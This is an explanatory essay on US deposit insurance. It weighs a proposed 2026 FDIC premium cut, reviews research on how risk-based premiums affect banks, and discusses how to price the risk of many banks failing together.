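A better argument is that the fund would still grow. It gained about $17 billion a year at the old rates and would gain about $13 billion at the new ones, whereas in 1996 most banks stopped paying premiums completely. The fund has passed its legal minimum and has a $100 billion credit line from the Treasury, and the FDIC can raise rates again if losses return. Few banks look close to failing. The FDIC listed 39 problem banks in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026).

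Hill also wants to make failures cheaper, for example by letting investors from outside banking bid for failed banks. If that works, the fund will need less money for the same number of failures. But the FDIC would be cutting premiums before it knew whether the savings would come.

Banks supported the proposal, and the American Bankers Association welcomed it. The Independent Community Bankers of America says in *FDIC proposes reducing DIF assessments for community banks* that it has long wanted lower premiums for small banks once the fund reached 1.35 percent. In 1995, under an earlier name, it asked for a rate of 2 basis points. The comment period ended on August 31, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

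### The case against it

The timing of the cut is procyclical. The FDIC (2026) reported that banks made a profit of $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so they could easily afford to keep paying the higher premiums. If the FDIC has to reverse the cut, it will probably do so after a run of failures, when banks can't easily afford an increase. The FDIC wrote its 2010 plan for times like this, and the plan called for waiting until the reserve ratio reached 2 percent before the next rate cut.

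The new rates would also be lower than the steady rate from the simulation. The FDIC noted in 2010 that the average rate in good times is a little less than 1 basis point above the lowest rate. If that still holds, the average is now just under 6 basis points. The premium base is about $24 trillion, judging by the industry's profits and return on assets, so a $4 billion cut would lower the average by about 1.7 basis points, to a little over 4.

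The premium needed in the simulation was 8.47 basis points of domestic deposits. The FDIC now charges premiums on a base that was more than 50 percent larger than domestic deposits when it made the switch, so the equivalent rate was then at most 5.6 basis points. Deposits fund a larger share of banks' assets today, so the equivalent rate is somewhat higher now. Premiums before the cut are therefore close to what the FDIC thought it needed over the long run, and the cut would leave them at least a fifth too low.

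Risks have also grown since June. Interest rates rose sharply over the summer, and banks' unrealized losses on securities grew from $326.7 billion at the end of June to $486 billion at the end of September, EconoTimes reports. These losses were larger in 2023, and most banks can hold the securities until they are repaid. But losses of this kind brought down Silicon Valley Bank, and they hardly affect a large bank's premium.

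Congress could also lower the reserve ratio by insuring more deposits. American Banker's *Bank profits rise on lower provisions, stronger margins* reports that lawmakers were considering insurance of up to $10 million for business accounts that pay no interest. With the ratio at 1.48 percent, adding about $1.1 trillion of insured deposits would push the fund below its minimum. That is about 13 percent of the roughly $8 trillion in uninsured domestic deposits that banks held in late 2025.

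These objections are stronger than the case for the cut, mainly because banks gain so little from it. A lower rate poses little danger in any one year, but it costs the fund a lot of money when it lasts through a long calm period, as happened in the decade after 1996.

### How much later the fund reaches 2 percent

To estimate the delay, suppose the fund starts at the mid-2026 ratio of 1.48 percent, with about $11 trillion in insured deposits and a balance of about $163 billion. It earns 4 percent interest, or about $6.5 billion in the first year. At current premium rates, the fund grows by about $17 billion that year, so premiums must add about $10.5 billion after operating costs and losses. The cut reduces the premium contribution to $6.5 billion. The estimate also assumes that premiums grow in line with insured deposits, no large bank fails, and the cut takes effect at once.

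If insured deposits grow by 4 percent a year, interest just keeps the fund level with them, and only premiums raise the ratio. Each year they add 0.0955 percentage points without the cut ($10.5 billion as a share of $11 trillion) and 0.0591 with it:

without the cut: 0.52 ÷ 0.0955 = 5.4 years

with the cut: 0.52 ÷ 0.0591 = 8.8 years

The fund would reach 2 percent in the spring of 2035 instead of late 2031. The result changes a lot with the growth of deposits:

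| Yearly growth of insured deposits | Years to 2% without the cut | Years to 2% with the cut | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 5.4 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| 6% | 8.6 | 21.7 | 13.1 |

Insured deposits grew by only 1.2 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Balance Sheet* (2026), but the FDIC assumed 5 percent growth when it planned for the last crisis. If deposits grew by more than about 7 percent a year, they would outgrow the fund, and it would never reach the two percent target at the lower premium rates.

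Losses would add to the delay. Replacing the roughly $13 billion that the FDIC expected to lose on First Republic would take a little over a year's worth of net premiums at current rates, or two years' worth at the reduced rates.

### What the law requires and what the board decides

Congress has set only a minimum for the FDIC's target reserve ratio, 1.35 percent. If the ratio falls below that, the FDIC must adopt a plan to restore it, normally within eight years. Since the 2006 reform it can also charge every bank when the fund is full, so it no longer has to set a zero rate as it did after 1996. This change and the end of compulsory dividends make it much easier for a board to keep premiums up, but these rules don't require it to do so when the ratio is above 1.35 percent.

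The board chose the 2 percent target itself and sets the target again every year. By law, it must consider the risk of losses, economic conditions and the need to avoid sharp swings in premiums. The FDIC noted in 2010 that the law attaches no consequences to the target. Missing it does not trigger higher rates, and a later board could lower it to 1.35 percent without asking Congress. The board kept 2 percent for 2026 and voted on the 2027 figure on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026), which does not give the number.

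The board also sets premium rates. It normally has to publish a proposed change and take comments first, though in 2010 its rules already let it raise or lower all rates by up to 3 basis points without doing so. In 2022 the FDIC promised in a regulation to keep the higher rates until the fund reached 2 percent, but a new regulation can undo that promise.

The next dispute could be over dividends. At the current pace, the reserve ratio will pass 1.5 percent within months, and above that level the law lets the FDIC pay out the whole excess. In 2010 the FDIC proposed to suspend these dividends permanently, but the board could reverse a suspension made at its own discretion.

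## Whether risk-based premiums changed what banks did

Banks became much safer in the years after risk-based premiums began in 1993, but the economy also recovered in those years, and regulators gained the power to restrict banks that ran short of capital. Because premiums and those restrictions used the same capital thresholds, a bank that raised its total capital ratio from 7 to 8 percent could both save 1 to 3 basis points in premiums and escape limits on its growth. Its accounts can't show which incentive it was responding to. The same problem arose after 2010, when the FDIC changed its premium base and formulas while Congress and regulators were rewriting many other banking rules.

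The record of failures doesn't show whether premiums changed what banks did either. It is good evidence that the FDIC's formulas, especially the 2016 one, ranked banks by risk, but an insurer can rank banks correctly without changing their behavior. To test this, researchers need to compare similar banks that paid different premiums for reasons unrelated to their own risk.

Before risk-based premiums began, news that made them more likely raised the share prices of healthy, well-capitalized banks and lowered those of risky banks. This finding comes from Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian (1998), as summarized in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024). It suggests that investors expected the premiums to matter and knew which banks would pay more, but premiums could shift costs between banks even if none changed its lending.

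### Two funds with different prices

The closest thing to an experiment came in 1995 and 1996, when sound members of the bank fund paid 4 basis points and later nothing, while equally sound members of the savings fund still paid 23. The gap lasted six quarters, and the law barred institutions from simply switching funds. Shoukry, an FDIC economist, compared 565 savings-fund members with 539 similar bank-fund members.

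Between 1993 and 1997, deposits fell as a share of liabilities at the institutions that paid higher premiums, by about 1.2 percentage points relative to those that paid less. The institutions replaced nearly all of this money with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders, because the FDIC charged no premium on those loans. An institution with $1 billion in liabilities would have replaced about $12 million of deposits and saved about $28,000 a year in premiums.

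Other institutions looked for ways around the ban on switching. Seven companies that owned savings institutions applied for bank charters to open bank branches at the same locations and offer higher interest rates to persuade their own depositors to move. The chairman of one of them, TCF, complained that it paid at least $10 million a year on $5 billion of deposits while Bank of America paid $2,000 on about $200 billion.

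Banks that held deposits belonging to both funds had a less visible route. When such a bank sold deposits, its savings-fund total could, under the rules, fall by more than the buyer's rose. In mid-1995 Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint Financial. Home Savings' deposits in the savings fund fell by about $7 billion that year, but Greenpoint's rose by only about $3 billion. At 23 basis points, moving the other $4 billion out of the savings fund would have saved about $9 million a year. Shoukry found that banks of this type were more likely than others to sell deposits while the gap lasted.

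Most institutions could not avoid much of the cost. The extra premium was roughly 18 basis points of assets before tax, and savings-fund members' return on assets (profit as a share of assets) fell by about 16.5 basis points relative to the other group. That drop was a fifth of what savings-fund members had been earning. Small and medium-sized institutions bore most of the loss.

### The wider premium base of 2011

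In April 2011, the FDIC switched from charging premiums on domestic deposits to charging them on a wider base. The change applied to banks with a US charter but not to most US branches of foreign banks, because few of those branches have FDIC insurance. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013) used this difference to study how banks responded in *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks’ managed liabilities*.

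US-chartered banks, which could no longer cut their premiums by borrowing instead of taking deposits, increased their deposits from 66.7 percent of assets in September 2010 to 73.6 percent in mid-2012, a faster rise than any in the previous thirty years. The largest banks, which had borrowed the most from sources other than depositors, changed the most. US-chartered banks also repaid about $400 billion they had borrowed from their own offices abroad.

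Some of this would have happened anyway. The Federal Reserve was buying about $600 billion of Treasury bonds over the same months, and an investor who sells a bond to the Fed receives a bank deposit in return. Between September 2010 and June 2011, households reduced their holdings of Treasury securities and added $240 billion to their deposits, half of the $480 billion increase in deposits at US-chartered banks. Congress had also temporarily insured the full balance of accounts that paid no interest, and banks had been relying more on deposits since late 2008.

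The comparison with foreign branches is more convincing, because the Fed's purchases affected them too. The Fed paid for the bonds by creating reserves, balances that banks hold at the Fed, and paid 25 basis points of interest on them. A bank could borrow overnight at 18 basis points, leave the money at the Fed and make a profit of 7 basis points. A 10-point premium on the borrowed money would turn that profit into a 3-point loss, but an uninsured foreign branch paid no premium and still made the 7 points.

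Foreign branches took roughly two thirds of the new reserves, although they had assets of only about $1.5 trillion, against more than $10 trillion at US-chartered banks. In the Fed's first round of purchases, before the premium change, they had taken between a quarter and a third. Kreicher and colleagues also examined almost 2,000 individual institutions. Reserves as a share of assets rose by 5 percentage points more at uninsured institutions than at insured ones during the second round, after no clear difference during the first.

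Another possible explanation is that the European debt crisis led foreign banks to hoard cash. To allow for this, Kreicher and colleagues compared insured and uninsured US offices of the same foreign banking groups. The uninsured offices again added more reserves, by about 6.5 percentage points of assets, but this estimate covers only about 150 offices and is much less precise. Euro-area banks also added fewer reserves than banks from countries with less serious debt problems.

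Overnight interest rates also fell, with the average rate on federal funds (overnight loans of reserves) dropping from 18.5 basis points in the last quarter of 2010 to 9.3 in the second quarter of 2011. Kreicher and colleagues conclude that banks passed most of the new charge on to their lenders by offering them less interest. The extra reserves may also have pushed rates down, so the premium's share of the fall is uncertain.

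Together with the evidence from 1995, this is strong evidence that premiums change how banks fund themselves. The 2011 change probably left US-chartered banks with steadier funding. But foreign branches financed their new reserves largely with funds from their own offices abroad, and their share of US banking assets reached a record. Some of the borrowing the FDIC had begun to charge for had in effect moved to institutions it did not insure. Kreicher and colleagues call the effect on global financial stability "at best ambiguous". Their results also provide little evidence about risk-based pricing, because a single rate on the wider base would have had much the same effect.

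### Higher premiums and the amount of lending

In January 2009 the FDIC raised every bank's premium rate by 7 basis points. Hess and Rhee (2022), in *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, compared banks with credit unions, member-owned lenders that are insured by a different agency and whose premiums did not change that quarter. Banks' quarterly loan growth fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to credit unions'. The relative fall was about 2 points at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and there was no clear effect at banks with more than $10 billion. Banks did not clearly reduce the interest they paid depositors.

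The estimate seems too large for the premium to explain by itself. The average bank in the study had about $775 million in loans for every $1 billion of deposits, so 1.6 points is about $12 million of lending. The extra premium on those deposits was $700,000 a year. Lending therefore fell within three months by about 18 times the yearly increase in premiums. The FDIC's estimate in 2000 implied a ratio of about 7.

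Early 2009 was also one of the worst periods of the crisis, and banks lent much more to businesses and against property than credit unions did. Hess and Rhee got similar results when they gave more weight to credit unions whose balance sheets resembled those of small banks, but the two groups' borrowers may still have fared differently. A later test supports the direction of the effect but suggests it was smaller. When the FDIC cut rates in 2011, banks' loan growth rose by only 0.3 percentage points relative to credit unions'.

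Hess and Rhee also studied the gap between the two funds in 1995 and found that lending grew faster at the banks whose premiums had fallen. Shoukry found the opposite, with faster loan growth at the savings institutions that were still paying 23 basis points. Hess and Rhee compared the quarters just before and after the change, while Shoukry followed a different sample for several years. Higher premiums may therefore reduce lending at first and encourage it later, or one of the results may be wrong. A bank that lends less also does not necessarily lend more safely.

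### Did banks take less risk?

The evidence that premiums made banks safer is much thinner, and most of it comes from one part of Shoukry's study. In 1996 the bank fund's rates were lower than the savings fund's and further apart. Its worst class paid 27 basis points more than its best, compared with 8 in the savings fund. If premiums discourage risk, members of the bank fund should have been more likely than members of the savings fund to move into a better class and less likely to fall into a worse one. Shoukry found both patterns in some quarters while the two funds' rates differed or just before. In most other quarters, when the funds charged the same rates, their members behaved alike.

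The timing supports Shoukry's interpretation, but the rates give reason to doubt it. In 1996, a well-capitalized bank with an examination rating of 3 would have saved 3 basis points by reaching the best class. A savings institution in the same position would also have saved 3, with its rate falling from 26 to 23. At the end of 1995, about three quarters of the bank-fund members outside the best class stood to save exactly as much by reaching it as they would have in the savings fund.

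The smallest fall from the best class raised premiums by 3 basis points in both funds. Only bigger falls cost more in the bank fund than in the savings fund. A well-capitalized bank whose rating dropped from 2 to 4 would have paid 17 basis points more in the bank fund, compared with 6 in the savings fund. The bank fund's steeper schedule could therefore have influenced most of these banks only if they worried about a bigger fall. That is possible, but the incentive is weaker than the overall gap of 27 basis points suggests.

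Shoukry also argues that small penalties are enough, because taking more risk did not seem to increase profits. Among institutions that all paid 23 basis points, those with less capital or a worse examination rating did not earn more. But bad loans reduce both profits and capital, so this comparison can't show what a bank expected to earn when it made the loans. Shoukry acknowledges that risk may have been profitable for some banks even if it wasn't on average, and those are the banks that a premium most needs to deter.

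Higher premiums can also push banks toward risks that the insurer doesn't charge for. During the gap, savings-fund members held less cash, bought fewer securities and made more loans, which left them less able to meet sudden withdrawals. Shoukry sees this as an attempt to earn back the premium.

*Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage* (Kim and Rezende, 2019) found a similar response on a smaller scale. From 2011 to 2016 the FDIC's formula produced a rate for each sound small bank, but no bank in the sample paid less than 5 basis points. Banks with calculated rates of 4 and 4.9 both paid 5, while banks with calculated rates above 5 paid the calculated rate. If premiums affect behavior, the relationship between the calculated rate and what banks do should change at 5.

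Kim and Rezende studied whether premiums changed the behavior of banks with assets between $100 million and $5 billion. They estimated that an extra basis point on the premium would cut the average bank's excess reserves, the money it keeps at the Fed beyond what the rules require, from $5.6 million to $0.8 million. It would also raise the bank's overnight loans to other banks from about $4 million to $17 million. These amounts are small, and the estimates are imprecise, with a range of about 45 to 99 percent for the fall in reserves.

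Banks paid the same premium on both kinds of asset, so they couldn't lower their bill by switching from one to the other. Kim and Rezende (2023), in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Bank Risk*, suggest that premiums narrow banks' profit margins and lead them to "search for yield". On this account, a higher premium led banks to swap assets with no credit risk for assets with a little.

Kim and Rezende's data also show no cluster of banks with calculated rates at or just around 5 basis points, which would be expected if many banks had tried to lower their measured risk. A bank with a rate of 6 could save money by becoming safer, but only until its rate reached 5. They point out that a bank would find it hard to control its rate precisely, because the formula combined several financial ratios with examination ratings. The saving may also have been too small to be worth the trouble.

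### What one bank stood to gain

The average bank in Kim and Rezende's study earned 1.06 percent of its assets a year. At that rate, a bank with $1.1 billion in assets and a premium base of $1 billion would have earned about $11.7 million. The lowest and highest premiums for a sound, established bank of this size differed at the time by $400,000 a year, a little over 3 percent of that profit.

Suppose this bank moves $200 million from ordinary mortgages into construction loans that pay 1 percentage point more. It expects higher loan losses to use up 0.4 points of that, so its expected profit rises by $1.2 million before any change in its premium. Suppose also that the move raises its chance of failing in a given year from 0.1 to 1 percent, and that its failure would cost the FDIC $150 million. The FDIC's expected loss rises by more than the bank gains:

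(1% − 0.1%) × $150 million = $1.35 million

If the bank's premium rose by the same 13.5 basis points, the move would lose money. The table shows the most its premium could actually have risen while the bank stayed well capitalized with an examination rating of 1 or 2. For simplicity, the premium base is $1 billion throughout, and the rates exclude adjustments for debt and brokered deposits.

| Period | Largest possible rise (basis points) | Yearly cost to the bank | Expected gain left from the move |
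|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2006 | 0 | $0 | $1.2 million |
| January 2007–March 2009 | 2 | $200,000 | $1.0 million |
| April 2009–June 2016 | 4 | $400,000 | $0.8 million |
| Since July 2016 | 13 | $1.3 million | −$0.1 million |

Even now, the bank would pay the full 13 points more only if the move took it from the lowest rate to the highest. If it moved halfway up the range, it would pay $650,000 more and keep $550,000 of the gain.

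For most of this history, the premium gave a sound bank little reason to avoid risk. Capital rules could easily matter more. If a regulator made the bank raise another $10 million from shareholders who expected a return 10 percentage points above the bank's borrowing rate, the requirement would cost the bank $1 million a year, as much as a premium of 10 basis points on a $1 billion assessment base.

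A bank's total premium could be much larger than the part it could control. Zions Bancorporation, a regional banking group in Hess and Rhee's study, paid $6.5 million in premiums in 2007 and $102 million in 2010, when it lost $296 million. The FDIC had raised rates for every bank, so Zions could have avoided only part of the increase by being safer.

The studies of bank behavior all use data from before July 2016. That month, the FDIC introduced the first rates that could cancel the gain in this example even if the bank kept its good rating. The studies are therefore evidence about small penalties and can't show how sound banks have responded to the larger ones.

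## Pricing bank failures that happen together

A premium equal to a bank's expected loss does not reflect when the bank is likely to fail. Thirty failures in the same year may empty an insurer's fund, even if each bank had paid the right premium for its own risk.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $100 million. The insurer expects one failure a year, so it charges each bank $1 million and collects $100 million. If the failures are independent, ten or more banks would fail in the same year about once in 13 million years.

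Now suppose the banks share a risk, such as a fall in house prices. One year in fifty is bad, and each bank then has a 30 percent chance of failing. In other years the chance is about 0.41 percent, so the average is the same as before:

(1/50 × 30%) + (49/50 × 0.41%) = 1%

The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but a bad year costs about $3 billion, or thirty years of premiums. Ten or more banks now fail in the same year about once every fifty years.

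In an ordinary year the insurer gains about $59 million on average, so the gains from 49 ordinary years cover the loss from one bad year. But ignoring interest, there is a 63 percent chance that the bad year comes before the fund is large enough to cover it.

Insuring more banks doesn't protect the insurer from failures that happen together. With 10,000 banks, each a hundredth of the size, independent failures would cost between about $80 million and $120 million in 95 percent of years, but with the shared risk a bad year would still cost about $3 billion. Real banks do share risks. *Deposit Insurance* (Pennacchi, 2009) reports that the market values of 68 US banks' capital had an average correlation of 37.5 percent from 1987 to 1996, where zero would mean no tendency to move together.

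### Deposit insurance as a put option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, priced deposit insurance as a put option on the bank's assets, meaning the right to sell them at a fixed price. If the assets fall below what the bank owes depositors, its owners can walk away, and the insurer in effect buys the assets at that fixed price, which is the full amount of the deposits. Merton calculated the value of the insurance from the value of the bank's assets and how much that value moves.

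For a bank funded only by insured deposits and its owners' capital, the formula is:

value of insurance = D × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(V ÷ D) + σ²T ÷ 2] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

V is the market value of the bank's assets, and D is the present value of its deposits. T is the number of years until the insurer next checks the bank and can close it. σ is the volatility, or how much the assets' yearly return varies. N gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number.

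The table applies the formula to a bank with $1 billion in deposits that the insurer checks after a year.

| Value of assets | Volatility | Value of insurance | Basis points of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.08 billion | 5% | $1.4 million | 14 |
| $1.04 billion | 5% | $6.3 million | 63 |
| $1.08 billion | 10% | $13.2 million | 132 |

Halving the bank's capital makes the insurance more than four times as expensive, and doubling the volatility makes it more than nine times as expensive. A small error in either input can therefore produce a badly wrong premium.

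Both inputs are hard to get because most bank loans have no market price. An insurer can estimate them from the price and volatility of a bank's shares, but most banks' shares don't trade. *A General Martingale Approach to Measuring and Valuing the Risk* (Jarrow, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) models the FDIC's losses using share prices from 267 bank stocks that were large and actively traded enough, at a time when the FDIC insured about 9,000 institutions. Jarrow, Bennett and colleagues also thought option models suited a bank's managers better than its regulators, who know less about the bank's condition.

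Economists still use Merton's method despite these problems. The Kansas City Fed, for example, has applied it to the cost of insuring stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

### Why a premium equal to expected loss is too low

Pennacchi compares deposit insurance with a credit default swap, a contract that pays an investor if a borrower defaults. Suppose a five-year Treasury note pays 4 percent and a bank's five-year note pays 6 percent. An investor who buys the bank's note and pays 2 percentage points a year for a swap earns a safe 4 percent, the same as on the Treasury note. The fair price of insuring the bank's debt is therefore 2 percentage points a year.

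That price covers more than the expected loss. Defaults are most common in recessions, when investors are also losing money on other things, so they want extra pay for the risk. Pennacchi argues that taxpayers who stand behind deposit insurance bear the same kind of risk and should also be paid extra for it. If the insurer charges only the expected loss, banks get their insurance for less than it is worth.

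The example with 100 banks can include this by counting each dollar lost in the bad year as two. Bad years account for $60 million of the yearly expected loss (one fiftieth of $3 billion), and ordinary years for the other $40 million. The fair premium for all the banks together becomes:

(2 × $60 million) + $40 million = $160 million a year

A premium of $100 million would then subsidize the banks by $60 million a year. The size of the subsidy depends on the weight of two, which is only an illustration, but any weight above one produces some subsidy.

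The subsidy also goes mostly to the banks that make bad years worse. Suppose a steady bank has a 1 percent chance of failing every year, while a recession-prone bank has a 50 percent chance of failing in a bad year and no chance in other years. Both have an expected loss of $1 million a year. If bad-year losses count double, the steady bank should pay $1.02 million and the recession-prone bank $2 million. If each pays only its expected loss, the recession-prone bank pays half of what it should.

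Pennacchi shows that ranking banks by expected loss can put them in the wrong order. The first bank in the table has insurance worth $1.4 million a year. If its assets earn 1 percentage point more on average than Treasury securities, its expected loss is about $870,000. If it switches to assets that are equally volatile but more exposed to recessions, investors will expect a higher return, say 2 points above Treasuries. The extra income makes the bank less likely to fail on average, so its expected loss drops to about $520,000. The insurance is still worth $1.4 million, because the remaining failures are more concentrated in recessions. An insurer that charged the expected loss would cut the bank's premium by $350,000 a year for taking on more of the risk that other banks share.

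Pennacchi expects such pricing to push banks toward insured deposits and toward the same recession-prone loans, so that more banks fail together. An article on the economics site VoxEU cites evidence that banks favor recession-prone investments, and adds that few if any national deposit insurers charge banks for holding them. More recent research finds that US banks also take in more insured deposits as they become riskier and uninsured depositors leave.

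### Using market prices

Duffie, Jarrow and colleagues proposed in 2003 to calculate the missing charge from the prices of banks' debt. The insurer first estimates a bank's chance of failing from past failures, then compares it with the chance implied by the interest that investors demand on the bank's debt. If the estimate from past failures is 1 percent and the one from debt prices is 2 percent, the insurer doubles the premium.

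When Britain began guaranteeing banks' new debt in October 2008, it set each bank's fee directly from market prices. A bank paid 50 basis points plus the median price of five-year credit default swaps on its debt over the previous twelve months. The FDIC began guaranteeing bank debt at about the same time, but it charged 50 to 100 basis points depending on the debt's maturity, regardless of how risky the bank was.

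Pennacchi told the Illinois News Bureau in January 2009 that moving to market-based rates would roughly double what US banks were paying for deposit insurance. Investors were unusually frightened that winter, so the gap between market-based rates and actual premiums may be smaller in normal times.

One objection to basing premiums on market prices is that premiums would jump around with them. To steady premiums, Pennacchi proposes selling each bank five-year insurance in overlapping slices and repricing only a fifth of it each year. Banks would pay steadier premiums but higher ones on average, because the insurer could not raise most of its prices when a recession began.

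Investors expect governments to rescue the largest banks, which lowers the interest these banks pay and the price of credit default swaps on their debt. Premiums based on market prices would therefore be too low for the banks whose failure could do the most damage.

### When failed banks have no buyers

The examples so far assume that a failure costs the insurer the same in any year. But in a crisis few banks are healthy enough to buy a failed one, so each failure can cost the insurer more. Failures that happen together can therefore raise the expected loss itself.

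Consider two banks, each with $1 billion in deposits and a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. If one fails alone, the other will buy its assets for $900 million, and the insurer loses $100 million. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who know less about banking and will pay $700 million, so the insurer loses $300 million on each bank. When the two banks lend to different industries and fail independently, the expected loss on each is:

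(1.96% × $100 million) + (0.04% × $300 million) = $2.08 million a year

When they lend to the same industry and always fail together, it is:

2% × $300 million = $6 million a year

The fair premium nearly triples, although neither bank is more likely to fail. When a very large bank fails, it is similar to two banks failing together, because few rivals could afford to buy the large bank.

Some economists would charge still more, because governments tend to rescue banks when many are failing. If bankers expect this, each has a reason to copy the others' investments, since a bank that fails alone gets no help. Suppose a rescue would leave each bank's owners with $50 million. Lending to the same industry raises the two banks' chance of failing together by 1.96 percentage points, which is worth about $1 million a year to each bank's owners. The insurer would have to add at least some of that to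 the premium to remove the temptation. It could add less if a bank that survived alone could expect to buy its failed rival cheaply.

A premium that accounted for banks failing together would be difficult to run, because each bank's rate would depend on what other banks were doing. A bank's rate could rise because thousands of competitors had copied its lending. The bank could reasonably complain that it had changed nothing, even though its failure had become more expensive for the insurer.

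### Estimating the worst years

An insurer can also start from the probability distribution of the losses it might face. In *Deposit Insurance and Risk Management of the U.S. Banking System*, Kuritzkes, Schuermann and Weiner propose using that distribution to set both the fund's size and banks' premiums. The insurer chooses how often the fund should be large enough to cover losses, then uses the distribution to find the size required.

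With the 100 banks that share a risk, a fund large enough for 95 percent of years needs only $200 million, because the insurer has to allow for at most two failures. A fund large enough for 99 percent of years needs $3 billion. It is so much larger because bad years make up 2 percent of all years, so it has to cover some of them. An insurer that thought bad years came once in 200 years would conclude that a small fund was enough at the 99 percent level too.

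FDIC economists and academics built a model of this kind in the early 2000s. It repeatedly simulated interest rates, house prices and bank share prices. In each simulation, it calculated every bank's deposits, its chance of failing and the share of deposits the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. It then picked failures at random using those chances and added up the losses. Jarrow and colleagues reported early results in November 2003, and *A Loss Default Simulation Model of the Federal Bank Deposit Insurance Funds* (Bennett, Nuxoll and colleagues, 2005) reported later ones. The table gives the average loss and the loss exceeded in only 1 percent of simulations.

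| | Average loss, 2003 version | Average loss, 2005 version | 1-in-100 loss, 2003 version | 1-in-100 loss, 2005 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over five years | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $27 billion |
| Over ten years | $0.7 billion | $21 billion | $3.1 billion | $109 billion |

The estimate of an extreme loss over ten years rose about 35-fold in two years. The early version covered the ten years from the end of 2002, which included most of the bank failures that cost the fund more than $70 billion. Those losses were roughly twenty times the early version's estimate of a 1-in-100 loss. They would have been unlikely under the later version too, but well within its range.

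The early version of the simulation made bad years too mild. Once it had set economic conditions, banks failed independently, as in the example with 100 banks, so the size of the worst losses depended on how strongly those conditions affected each bank. Jarrow and colleagues tested a case in which bank share prices fell by about 30 percent and house prices stopped rising. The expected number of failures rose from about one a quarter to 1.7, or about seven a year, compared with the 157 banks that failed in 2010.

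The early version also treated each kind of asset as losing the same share of its value in a boom as in a slump, although failed banks are hardest to sell in a slump. Its estimates showed that rising house prices tended to make banks more likely to fail, which Jarrow and colleagues called counterintuitive. Its failure rates came from data going back to 1984, including hundreds of failures a year in the late 1980s, so having a crisis in the data did not guarantee a realistic estimate of the next one.

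Both versions used the method of Duffie and colleagues but set the multiplier for investors' dislike of default risk to 1, which means no markup. Bennett and colleagues planned to try market estimates of the multiplier later.

### What the FDIC's formulas charge for

None of the FDIC's premium formulas has charged a bank for being likely to fail when other banks do. Pennacchi made this criticism in 2009, when the formulas relied on debt ratings and on the chance that examiners would downgrade a bank. Neither measure distinguishes a bank that would get into trouble alone from one that would get into trouble in a recession. The large-bank scorecard of 2011 and the small-bank model of 2016 use many more measures, but these describe each bank on its own.

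A few parts of the formulas come close to pricing failures that happen together. Both formulas charge more for construction loans and other lending that lost heavily in past crises, so a bank exposed to the usual causes of a crisis tends to pay more. But it pays the same rate whether it is the only bank making such loans or one of thousands. A bank also pays a charge for holding other insured banks' long-term debt, which is one way a failure spreads. For the most complicated banks, the FDIC also measures how much each would lose if a big borrower or trading partner defaulted, but not how many banks would fail at once.

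The law seems to allow a direct charge for the risk that banks fail together, because it requires the FDIC to consider the likely size of its loss on a bank, and that loss is larger when there are few buyers. In its 2000 review, however, the FDIC separated the pricing of insurance for individual banks, including expected-loss pricing, from the question of how to pay for losses. It treated the danger of many failures at once mostly as part of how to pay for losses.

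One argument for leaving shared risk out of premiums is political. Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without being accused of unfairness. But a premium that ignored regional differences would not have reflected Texas banks' dependence on oil, one of the largest shared risks of the 1980s.

The surplus would also cause trouble. In the example, banks pay $160 million a year for losses that average $100 million, so the fund grows by $60 million a year, plus interest, indefinitely. Banks would call that an overcharge and ask for the money back, as they have whenever the fund was full. Pennacchi accepts that fair premiums can't be combined with a stable reserve ratio. He proposes abolishing the fund and letting the Treasury keep the profit in good years and cover the loss in bad ones. If Congress insisted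 on a fund, the FDIC could refill it through a separate charge without changing the price of risk.

The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of independent banking experts, thought the 1991 reforms had already reduced the danger. In its reply to the FDIC's 2000 options paper, it argued that the agency had given too little weight to those reforms, which raised capital requirements, made regulators act earlier and made banks responsible for the fund's losses. Eight years later, the reforms did not prevent hundreds of bank failures, though banks did refill the fund.

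The strongest objection is that crises are rare, which makes their cost hard to estimate. The two versions of the FDIC model show how much those estimates can vary. An insurer could still add a small surcharge for recession-prone banks without knowing the exact amount they should pay. That would be closer to the right price than the surcharge of zero the FDIC has used.

### Paying for bad years in other ways

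The FDIC has relied on a larger fund, later charges, credit from the Treasury and capital rules rather than charging for shared risk in its premiums. The 2 percent target, which came from the 2010 simulation, is meant to let the fund survive a crisis. In the example, a $3 billion fund would cover most of the losses in a typical bad year, but steady banks would have paid into it at the same rate as other banks with the same expected loss.

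If the fund were empty when the bad year came, the insurer could borrow $3 billion and collect it from the 70 or so surviving banks. Each would owe about $5.4 million a year for eight years, on top of its normal $1 million premium. Half of the recession-prone banks would have failed and would owe nothing, while nearly all the steady ones would have survived. Charging afterward therefore raises the money but puts much of the cost on banks that did little to cause the bad year.

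Treasury credit protects taxpayers only if banks repay it, which is less certain after a very large loss. The Cato Institute points out that Congress capped premiums in 1935, which in effect left the risk of a catastrophe with the federal government until 1991. Pennacchi thinks governments find ways to spare banks in a crisis even when the law makes the banks liable, and cites the sale of Wachovia, a large failing bank, as an example.

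In September 2008 Citigroup bid for Wachovia on terms that would make the FDIC responsible for losses above $42 billion on a large group of loans. The next day the Treasury relaxed a limit on how much of a failing bank's losses its buyer could deduct from taxable income. Wells Fargo then made a higher bid that needed no help from the FDIC. Pennacchi estimates that the new rule let Wells Fargo deduct an extra $55.4 billion, which would save it about $19.4 billion in tax. Taxpayers bore that cost, which did not appear in the insurance fund's accounts.

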